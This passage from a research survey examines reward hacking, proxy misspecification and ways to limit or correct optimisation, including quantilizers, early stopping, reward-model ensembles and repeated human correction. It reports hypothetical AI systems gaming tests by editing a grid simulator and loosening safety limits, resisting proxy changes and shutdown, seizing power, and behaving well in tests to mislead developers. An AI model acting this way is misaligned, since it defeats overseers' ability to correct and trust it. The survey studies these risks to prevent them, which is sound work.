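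Xia and colleagues tried to correct both problems by rebalancing the groups and adding a reward model trained on general human preferences, which can account for qualities that none of the criteria cover. The table shows how the resulting models performed on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Training reward | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
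| Rubric | 70.8 | 67.4 |
| Rubric with groups rebalanced | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| General preferences only | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Rubric and general preferences, without overlap | 81.2 | 79.6 |

Widening the specification helped, but general preferences alone did almost as well as the combination, so most of the improvement came from a better overall judgement rather than a longer list. When Xia and colleagues gave each group equal weight, the late average fell to 64.8 because the groups whose scores varied most dominated the total. Rebalancing worked when they first put all the groups on a common scale.

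Every trained model in this experiment scored higher on Arena-Hard than the untrained one, even though the plain rubric made answers less concise. Neglecting a criterion therefore did less harm than the rest of the training did good, at least on this benchmark.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests the effect of adding to a rubric more directly, by giving each group in its grouped rubric an extra clause that describes a way to fail, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 with these clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

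Yang and colleagues got better results by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model could not rely on the same criterion always earning points. For their largest model, removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late average from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. In medicine, removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse still, with a late average of 27.0%.

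### Proxies that lose their correlation with the goal

In most of these studies, the reference score comes from another model. Simulations can avoid this because their designers define the true reward and withhold it from the system. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used four such simulations and one language model task. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

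Their cases cover several kinds of error. Two of the proxies also appear in Pan and colleagues' work: the pandemic proxy that ignores political cost and the traffic proxy that uses average speed in place of commuting time. The blood glucose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin, while the true reward is the patient's health. Cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the correlation between average speed and commuting time in ordinary traffic.

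The table gives the true reward in each case, where higher is better. The penalty in the fourth column discourages the system from entering situations that are rare under the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
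| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five tasks. The first three tasks came from Pan and colleagues, who had already studied them as examples of reward hacking, so this result is not an estimate of how often proxies fail.

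The language model task follows Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and its result helps explain why their curves fall. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality, selecting among the original model's answers could at worst return the true score to its starting average, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy tails. In this task, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2, so either the errors were worse for bad answers, or training produced answers that the original model would almost never write.

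Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is 4 if the situations and actions the system produces are, on average, five times as common as they were under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If those situations and actions are, on average, more than about 12 times as common as under the base policy, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

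With the penalty, optimising the proxy improved on the base policy in all five tasks. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which designers normally cannot do. The improvement also varied widely, from about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks to only 11% in the pandemic task. Staying close to ordinary behaviour kept the pandemic system from doing much harm, but did not add the political cost missing from its proxy.

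## Limiting how strongly and how widely the system optimises

The pandemic system in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments did better when a penalty kept it close to ordinary behaviour, even with its proxy uncorrected. Weaker optimisation can help because the first improvements on a flawed proxy often serve the true goal too, while the last ones do not. The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could reach a true utility of 20 before the proxy peaked, but true utility was only 14.1 at that peak. Designers who cannot repair a specification may still be able to limit how far the AI pursues it, or how much of the world the AI changes.

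### Why the true score rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. Suppose a household robot cleans rooms and cooks meals. Cleaning a room uses one unit of battery, cooking a meal uses two, and the battery holds 14. People value a clean room and a meal equally, but the proxy counts a meal as much as three rooms. The robot starts with one room and three meals a day, and always changes its routine in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

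| Stage | Rooms | Meals | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Battery limit reached | 2 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Proxy's maximum | 0 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

At first the robot adds three meals for each extra room, and people gain from both. Once it reaches the battery limit, it can raise the proxy only by giving up two rooms for each extra meal, which makes people worse off.

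Karwowski and colleagues prove that along a path of this kind, the proxy increases less and less per unit of change in behaviour. Later parts of the path are therefore nearly at right angles to the direction that most increases the proxy, where a small error in the weights is enough to turn a gain into a loss. The researchers expect most training methods to follow roughly such a path.

### Stopping early

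The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector. While the gain is above that threshold, each step is an improvement under every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, but once it falls below, the next step would make things worse under at least one of them.

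For the robot, the true angle is 26.6 degrees and the proxy's weight vector has length 3.16, so the threshold is 1.41. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of change on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the robot at the battery limit, where true reward is 8. However, the rule does not correct the wrong weights. People would have much preferred 14 clean rooms and no meals, but the robot never moves in that direction.

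The rule guarantees that training never continues into a stretch where true reward falls, and it picks the point on the path with the best worst case. Both guarantees depend on θ. If the robot's designers had believed the angle was under 8 degrees, the rule would have let training continue to the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all.

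A large θ can also stop optimisation too early. Of the possible true rewards within 26.6 degrees of the robot's proxy, about two thirds would have kept rising after the stop. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most runs would have had no fall even without the rule. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

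The angle θ measures the effect of omissions as well as wrong weights. Leaving out one of 100 equally weighted coordinates turns the weight vector by 5.7 degrees. Designers can estimate θ if experts can score some of the system's behaviour directly, but experts will not mark down a fault that none of them has thought of.

### Quantilizers

Quantilization does not require an estimate of the proxy's error. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions people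 sometimes take.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which the method's guarantee rests. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let C be any cost that is never negative and that the proxy ignores. Since every action's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/q, the expected cost does too:

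expected C under the quantilizer ≤ (expected C under the base distribution) / q.

Suppose an AI chooses yearly plans for the care home from the range that human managers write. One plan in 10,000 leads to a disaster that reduces true utility by 1,000 units, so the average loss from a plan picked at random from this range is 0.1 units. Proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and true utility is the proxy score minus any loss from a disaster. The table assumes the worst case, in which the disastrous plans have the highest proxy scores.

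| q | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 0.01% | 4.9 |
| 0.14 | 9.3 | 0.07% | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 10% | −90 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 100% | −990 |

The specification is equally wrong in every row. Choosing from the top 14% nearly doubles what the managers achieve. Choosing from the top 1% raises the proxy score by another 0.65 points but eliminates that gain.

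The bound holds for any C, even if the disaster involves a coordinate that nobody has named or one that the proxy measures badly in rare conditions. The designers need only know that managers seldom cause serious harm of any kind. In Carey's version, a designer can leave something out of the stated goal as long as the people demonstrating the task respect it.

A KL penalty does not cap how much more likely an output can become. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, outputs that scored above 1,000 became ten million times as likely at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have made them at most a hundred times as likely. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, because the answer can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn. Best-of-64 can therefore multiply the expected hidden harm by at most 64.

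MIRI also reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all the hidden harm might come from that action. If the strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never includes, there is no limit to how bad the result might be.

### Where the quantilizer's bound stops helping

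A bound of ten times the ordinary harm is useful only if the ordinary harm is small. People's past actions are a fairly safe base for running a care home, because their results are known. They are a worse base for an AI that controls machinery no human has operated. A language model trained to imitate people may also produce dangerous plans more often than people do.

The base distribution also limits what the AI can achieve. If a researcher would propose a working cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will propose it at most once in ten million. For the quantilizer to propose the cure reliably, q has to be around one in a billion, and the bound then permits a billion times the harm expected from the researcher's own attempts. Getting an AI to do things that people almost never do therefore means giving up most of the protection.

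Carey shows that the guarantee depends on hidden errors being mostly harmful. Suppose one in a hundred ordinary plans has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another one in a hundred has a hidden cost of 1,000. These cancel on average, so ordinary plans look safe. But if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 happens to keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones, it loses 100 on average. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs are limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If only the costs are limited, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

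Repeated choices weaken the bound much more. Suppose managers skip the daily fire inspection one day in ten, usually without harm, but ten skipped days in a row would be disastrous. If they decide each day independently, the chance of skipping all of any given ten days is one in ten billion. Skipping scores highest on the proxy because it saves time, so a quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 skips every inspection, making the disaster certain even though each choice satisfies the bound. The AI could instead quantilize over complete ten-day plans, which would keep the chance of disaster to at most one in a billion, but it would then select from the top tenth only once every ten days. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends the method to sequences of choices by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. This generalises an easier case in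 which the costs of separate choices are independent.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing pinball without using a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true reward, and quantilizers beat them in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. A trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution in the theorem, and it learns from a limited set of recordings, so these results are more informative about the difficulty of building one than about the bound.

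MIRI also warns that any AI that aims only for a good enough score might reach it by building a second AI that maximises the score. A quantilizer would seldom do this if people seldom do, but that argument gets weaker as more people start building powerful AI systems.

### Holding the omitted coordinates fixed

An AI could also optimise at full strength but change fewer things. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, a maximiser pushes the coordinates omitted from the proxy to their minimum values because doing so frees resources. Their Proposition 2 rules this out by requiring every omitted coordinate to stay at its starting value. The proxy is the true utility function with those starting values filled in, so as long as the omitted coordinates do not move, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

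The recommender started with 3 on revenue, 3 on engagement quality, and 6 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If the last two stay at 6, the AI can raise the first two to 3.74 each, and true utility ends at 19.5, close to the best possible 20 and far above the 14.1 that the unrestricted AI reached. However, the restriction also keeps low values low. If diversity and well-being had started at 0, they would have stayed there, and the total would still be 14.1.

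Designers who could list the omitted coordinates would probably have put them in the proxy. A partial list helps only when the remaining coordinates cannot fall far. If the recommender's designers list diversity but forget well-being, true utility ends at 17.3. In the example with 100 coordinates and a floor of −5, if the specification omits two coordinates and the AI holds one of them fixed, it still drives the other to its floor. True utility then ends at −82.7, the same as when the specification omits only one coordinate and the AI does not hold it fixed.

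Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of coordinates. Other researchers have tried to restrict changes to the world as a whole, which does not require listing the coordinates. But a cure for cancer would change pensions, hospital budgets and the size of the population, so an AI that had to keep all of these constant could not provide a cure. It might also resist changes that people make themselves, since a rule to hold a coordinate fixed gives the AI a reason to control whatever might move it.

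### How much a designer would have to specify

If limits have drawbacks this large, designers might prefer to write a specification good enough for full optimisation. Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information such a specification would need. They define the status quo as the best result an AI could expect with no information about the world or people's wishes. They assume that fully optimising a goal that contains no information about those wishes would give a much worse result. A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold between these two.

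Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for a power grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The AI loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid both changes once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to forbid in advance.

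Their Theorem 1 puts a minimum on the information in any proxy that keeps a fully capable AI above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the AI's chance of bringing about the easiest outcome to attain when it aims for that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome. (Formally, D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one whose probability of heads equals the threshold and one whose probability of heads is slightly above the value of optimising the uninformed goal.) The factor 1/p appears because the AI may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the proxy has to rank enough good outcomes for at least one to be within reach.

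For a coding AI, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, so the designers would have to supply millions or billions of terabytes. But a terabyte is the information needed to describe an outcome exactly, while the theorem's minimum includes only the information needed to find some acceptable outcome. If the threshold is 0.5 and the uninformed goal is worth about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is much less than the data developers already use. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rarer than this, or much harder to attain.

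The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation inside each group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum can stay just as large, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But trained networks do generalise between groups, and Grace's optimism about learned values depends on that. The theorems show how hard specification would be for an AI that had to learn the value of each kind of outcome separately.

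By their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, a tightly limited AI can do better than the status quo however few bits the designers can supply, given the right proxy and level of optimisation pressure. The AI chooses only among policies that looked equally good before anyone had any information, and the proxy changes the odds between them. Suppose one such policy is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. A proxy that identifies the better one 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits and raises the expected result from 0.50 to 0.52. The theorem requires only that such policies sometimes differ in their true results. It does not give the size of the gain or a way for a designer to find the right level of pressure.

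### How much optimisation is too much

"Extinction-level Goodhart's law" is some researchers' name for the claim that almost any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. In the weak version, each goal has its own dangerous level of optimisation, which may be higher than any real system will reach. In a stronger, uniform version, a single level is dangerous for almost every goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone can accept a version of the law and still doubt that AI is a serious risk, because they expect no real system to reach the dangerous level.

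A quantitative version would relate the quality of a goal, the strength of optimisation and the badness of the result. It would have to distinguish the point where further optimisation starts to do harm from the later point where people would have been better off with no optimisation, and from the point of extinction. The proxy with a narrow spike shows how far apart the first two points can be. People's expected rating peaks when the optimiser's power k is about 180 and falls below its starting level of 0.5 at about 760. With a spike a thousand times narrower, these points move to about 630 and 1,450. The weak law's pattern holds for both proxies, but an optimiser with a power of 700 leaves people better off than no optimisation with either proxy, while one with a power of 1,200 does so only with the second.

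Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate the turning point in advance because it depends, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed, on the tail of the proxy's error. Measuring that tail would require an exact formula for the true goal, which designers lack. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation itself. This could mean stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size so that it cannot optimise past a certain point.

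Leaving a margin before the turning point can sacrifice little when most of the benefit comes early. In the spike example, stopping at k = 10 gives a rating of 0.90. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, if quality peaks at 55 answers, choosing the best of 5 gives about three quarters of the gain. In cases like these, a designer who knows the turning point only to within a factor of ten can still do well.

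But some turning points come very early. In one of the medical experiments with rubrics, most of the damage came within the first 50 training steps, so a developer who planned to stop at step 50 would have stopped too late. Developers can't choose a safe margin without some evidence about where the decline begins, and that evidence may not exist for failures that occur only in states no one has seen.

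### Whether competition would defeat these limits

An effective limit helps only if developers adopt it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI's capability also limits the value it can produce. Maier and colleagues note that leading laboratories are pursuing more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential. A developer that accepts a limit may also lose customers to competitors without one.

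The care-home plans show how this could happen. A developer who sets q at 0.01 instead of 0.1 sells an AI with an average proxy score of 9.95 instead of 9.5. In 99 cases out of 100, nothing goes wrong and the customers see a slightly better product. But worst-case expected true utility drops from 8.5 to just below zero. If ten developers each make one such choice, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%.

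Competition can also favour restraint. An AI that has passed its turning point is a worse product by its users' own standards, and users who notice will prefer a system that stopped earlier. For example, people soon tire of a chatbot that answers every question with 10,000 characters. Competition does little to correct harm that is rare or slow, or that falls on people other than the customer, and the pressure to optimise too far is strongest in these cases.

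If a limit applied to every developer, none would be at a disadvantage for accepting it. Someone would still have to check how strongly each system optimises, and an outsider cannot read q, θ or k directly from a trained model. Training time and model size are easier to inspect, but they predict the turning point poorly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model five times larger reached its peak at almost the same distance from its original behaviour.

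## Correcting the specification and allowing for doubt about it

Limiting optimisation does not correct a faulty specification, but designers can revise the specification while the AI is working. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people look at the state of the world at regular intervals, and each time they switch the AI off, keep its proxy or give it a new one. Every proxy still covers only some of the coordinates, but people can change which ones.

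### How repeated correction works

Regular reviews alone do not guarantee that an AI will cause no loss. Proposition 3 considers the worst way an AI could raise its proxy. Between two reviews, however close together, the recommender might gain a little advertising revenue while destroying a great deal of community well-being. This is possible in the model because the proxy has still gone up. The only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch the AI off immediately, which also prevents any gain.

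Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning it does not destroy resources. It never moves to one state if it could reach another with at least the same proxy score by changing some coordinate less and none more. An efficient recommender may still lower well-being, but only as much as it must to increase revenue or quality.

With this assumption, Theorem 3 implies that designers should include the coordinates with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resources). The proxy is then the true utility function with all other coordinates fixed at their present values. Near the starting state, every efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because the AI moves resources from less sensitive coordinates to more sensitive ones. Sensitivities shift as the state changes, but the resulting error grows with the square of the change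 while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger for small enough changes.

In the recommender, the sensitivity of a coordinate at level s is 1/(2s), so the lowest coordinates are the most sensitive. The table shows two rounds from the usual starting point, with proxies that cover two coordinates.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
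| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After round 1 (proxy: revenue + quality) | 5.5 | 3 | 4.97 | 6 | 19.47 |
| After round 2 (proxy: quality + diversity) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.97 | 4.97 | 19.95 |

In the first round, the AI raises only revenue, using up the spare resources and then taking more from diversity. True utility peaks at 19.49, when revenue and diversity are both 5.24, and the designers review the result slightly after that. The sensitivities are now 0.09 for revenue, 0.17 for quality, 0.10 for diversity and 0.08 for well-being, so the designers switch the proxy to quality and diversity. The AI then raises quality at the expense of well-being, and true utility comes close to its maximum of 20. If the designers had kept the first proxy, true utility would have ended at 14.1.

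Proposition 4 guarantees steady improvement if the AI cannot move the state out of the region where Theorem 3 applies before the next review. If that region extends 0.5 in every direction and people review the AI weekly, the AI may move the state by at most 0.5 a week. The guarantee does not cover an AI that changes the world faster than people can react.

Even with frequent reviews, progress can stall below the maximum. Suppose revenue, quality and diversity have all reached 4.62 while well-being is still at 6, for a total of 19.86. The three lowest coordinates are equally sensitive to resources, so a proxy that includes two of them may lead the AI to take resources from the third without raising the total.

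Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by also requiring the AI to hold the omitted coordinates fixed. Designers can then include the most and least sensitive coordinates in the proxy, such as diversity and well-being. The AI evens them out at 5.35 each, which raises the total to 19.95. Further rounds bring the total ever closer to 20. Each proxy needs only two coordinates, even if people care about a hundred.

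### What correction requires

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this method needs. Any coordinate may become the most sensitive one, so designers have to be able to measure them all. They also have to know how true utility responds to each coordinate in order to compute sensitivities. Proposition 5 also requires the AI to hold fixed some coordinates that perhaps nobody can measure.

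Choosing the coordinates takes somewhat less knowledge than this suggests, because ranking them by sensitivity is enough. An editor can often tell that a site lacks variety without having a formula for variety. But someone must measure variety to include it in the proxy, and Theorem 3 assumes that the proxy values the chosen coordinates just as true utility does. With the wrong weights, the AI could give up one included coordinate for another that is worth less. People also can't rank a coordinate they haven't thought of.

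Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimise it, and stop when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. But the rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the present one, since utility may fall from the first step.

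It can also be hard to tell whether the AI is raising or lowering true utility. If the effects on well-being take a year to appear, the recommender may have gone from its best state, worth 20, to the late stage, worth 16, before anyone objects. People also have to separate the AI's effects from other causes. A natural disaster could lower true utility while the AI is helping, and an unrelated boom could hide harm the AI is doing.

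Both methods assume that the AI lets people intervene, but an AI that plans ahead to maximise its first proxy has a reason to stop them. In the recommender, revenue and quality total 10 after the second round, but would have totalled 14.1 if the AI had prevented the change of proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the AI must not hinder people's ability to adjust it, but their model gives the AI no way to hinder this. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting AI systems to accept shutdown is easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

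### Dividing effort between possible values

An AI that knows its specification may be wrong has less reason to resist correction. It could also hedge by giving some resources to things that might matter. Stuart Armstrong's post *When Goodharting is optimal* describes when such hedging works.

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 100 among 100 coordinates. It is certain that 99 of them matter and thinks there is a 10% chance that the last one does. An AI that optimised only the most probable specification would give the last coordinate nothing. An AI that maximises expected utility divides the budget so that an extra unit is worth the same on every coordinate. With square-root returns, an extra unit on a coordinate at level x is worth p/(2√x), where p is the probability that the coordinate matters, so each allocation is proportional to p². With logarithmic returns, it is worth p/x, so each allocation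 is proportional to p.

| Returns | Average for the 99 certain coordinates | Doubtful coordinate | Doubtful share relative to a certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| x^0.9 | 1.01 | about 10^−10 | one ten-billionth |
| Square root | 1.01 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Logarithmic | 1.01 | 0.10 | 10% |

Doubt alone therefore gives little protection. With linear returns, the AI neglects the doubtful coordinate even if it is 99% likely to matter. This is the right choice if people's values really are linear. Armstrong thinks they have diminishing returns, so he concludes that the AI's candidate specifications have to include diminishing returns explicitly.

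When a coordinate can get very bad, even a small probability that it matters can be enough to protect it. In expected utility, a 10% chance of mattering has the same effect as 10% of the full weight. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates and a floor of −5, that weight left true utility at 60.8 instead of −82.7. But an AI that puts the probability below about 0.2% still pushes the coordinate to the floor.

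Such low probabilities are a real danger, because learning methods often favour simple hypotheses and human values are probably complicated. If each extra bit of description halves a specification's initial probability, one that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less likely. A specification missing from the AI's candidates has zero probability. No rule for averaging the candidates can solve this problem, which Armstrong thinks is probably the most important one to solve.

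The candidate specifications also need comparable scales. Suppose one has a probability of 99% and gives scores from 0 to 1, while another has a probability of 1% and gives scores from 0 to 1,000. The second can contribute as much as 10 to the expected score and the first only 0.99, so the AI mostly pursues the specification it considers almost certainly wrong. This could happen by accident whenever a faulty candidate gives enormous scores in some unusual state. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 removes the problem, although Armstrong notes that every standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

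Hedging sacrifices the least reward when one action does well under several candidate reward functions. Armstrong's robot assigns 50.1% probability to the reward on its left and 49.9% to the one on its right, so it normally goes left and gets an average of 0.501 per turn. If a third square gives 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, the robot chooses it and gets an average of 0.6, even though both rewards are linear. But if a square gives 1.5 under the first reward and −0.1 under the second, the robot chooses that square and does harm if the second reward is the true one.

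Armstrong's robot cannot learn which reward is right. If it could ask, it would earn a reward of 1 per turn instead of 0.501, so uncertainty gives an AI a reason to consult people and accept correction. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that such an AI may look for evidence in ways people would not want, such as scanning their brains, and may stop accepting correction once it is no longer uncertain. If the right specification was never among the candidates it considered, it may then be confidently wrong.

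### Judging by the worst score

Designers who do not trust the AI's probabilities can have it judge each state by its lowest score instead. If they apply the same rule to the coordinates themselves, the care-home AI needs a common scale but no weights. With a budget of 400, it chooses 10 on each of the four coordinates. But the rule can also sacrifice too much on the other coordinates to raise the lowest one. If the residents are so ill that a given level of health uses 100 times as much of the budget as before, the AI chooses about 2 on every coordinate, for a total of 7.9. Maximising the sum would give a total of 34.7, almost all of it from freedom, variety and honesty.

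The same idea applies to an ensemble, a group of reward models that each score the same answer. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, perhaps because it exploits a fault in one model, but the second has the higher minimum. The minimum overrates a bad answer only if every model does.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers using the five models' scores. The gold score did not fall when they used the minimum score, or the average minus a penalty for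 disagreement among the models. It did fall when they used the plain average and the labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final performance.

These are good results for errors that differ from one model to the next. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining seed as well as fine-tuning seed. Even then, some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased reward models, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for an ensemble of n models. It adds that ensemble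 members often come from the same base model, and that their shared errors limit the gain.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors reduce the benefit of using several judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as accurate as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

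Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose all five judges add two points for a confident tone. Their scores and disagreements are then the same as those of five accurate judges scoring answers that really are two points better. Only outside evidence, such as a fact check, can distinguish the two cases. A penalty for disagreement does not help, because the shared error doesn't make the judges disagree any more than they otherwise would.

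In a small audit on mathematics problems, a panel of five judges selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. Using the minimum of the judges' scores did no better, within the margin of error, than using their average. The model that wrote the answers was weak and produced no correct answer for 59% of the problems, so the audit provides little evidence about stronger systems.

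If every proxy in an ensemble omits the same coordinate, the ensemble gives no more protection against that omission than a single proxy would, however many proxies it contains. Suppose four proxies for the recommender each leave out a different coordinate. Maximising any one of them alone would lead to a total of 17.3, but an AI that maximises the lowest of the four scores puts 5 on every coordinate and reaches the full 20. If all four leave out well-being, the AI drives well-being to its floor and the total is 17.3 again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies, because the AI can use the resources freed by cutting well-being to raise all four scores at once.

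### Rejecting actions instead of perfecting goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces AI systems with a tangle of strange drives. They think such a system would most want a world that people would find worthless, and that a superintelligent one could take over and create it. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's long-term goals have to be exactly right if it is going to optimise them without limit. He also accepts that current methods probably cannot achieve this. But he denies that safety requires building an AI with goals fit for unlimited optimisation.

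His alternative is an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Even an AI with perfect long-term values might take over, since it could do more good in control than by leaving decisions to fallible people. An AI that rejects rogue actions leaves people in charge, so they can correct its other mistakes. Neth's rule and repeated correction both assume that the AI leaves people in charge in this way.

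Carlsmith expects this kind of motive to tolerate more error because it concerns actions rather than the state of the whole future. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs. An image classifier can do that well even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, but producing the most catlike image possible is a much harsher test of that concept.

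He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or if it behaves strangely but harmlessly where they differ. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, but even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible would not necessarily want power.

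A rule against rogue actions has to be correct in the situations where such actions are available, rather than in the states an optimiser ranks highest, as a specification of good outcomes must be. Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that existing models often behave well on unfamiliar inputs, but he sees two serious problems with relying on this. Good behaviour in situations where an AI could not have seized power is weaker evidence of how it would behave where it could, and an AI might behave well in tests only to mislead its developers.

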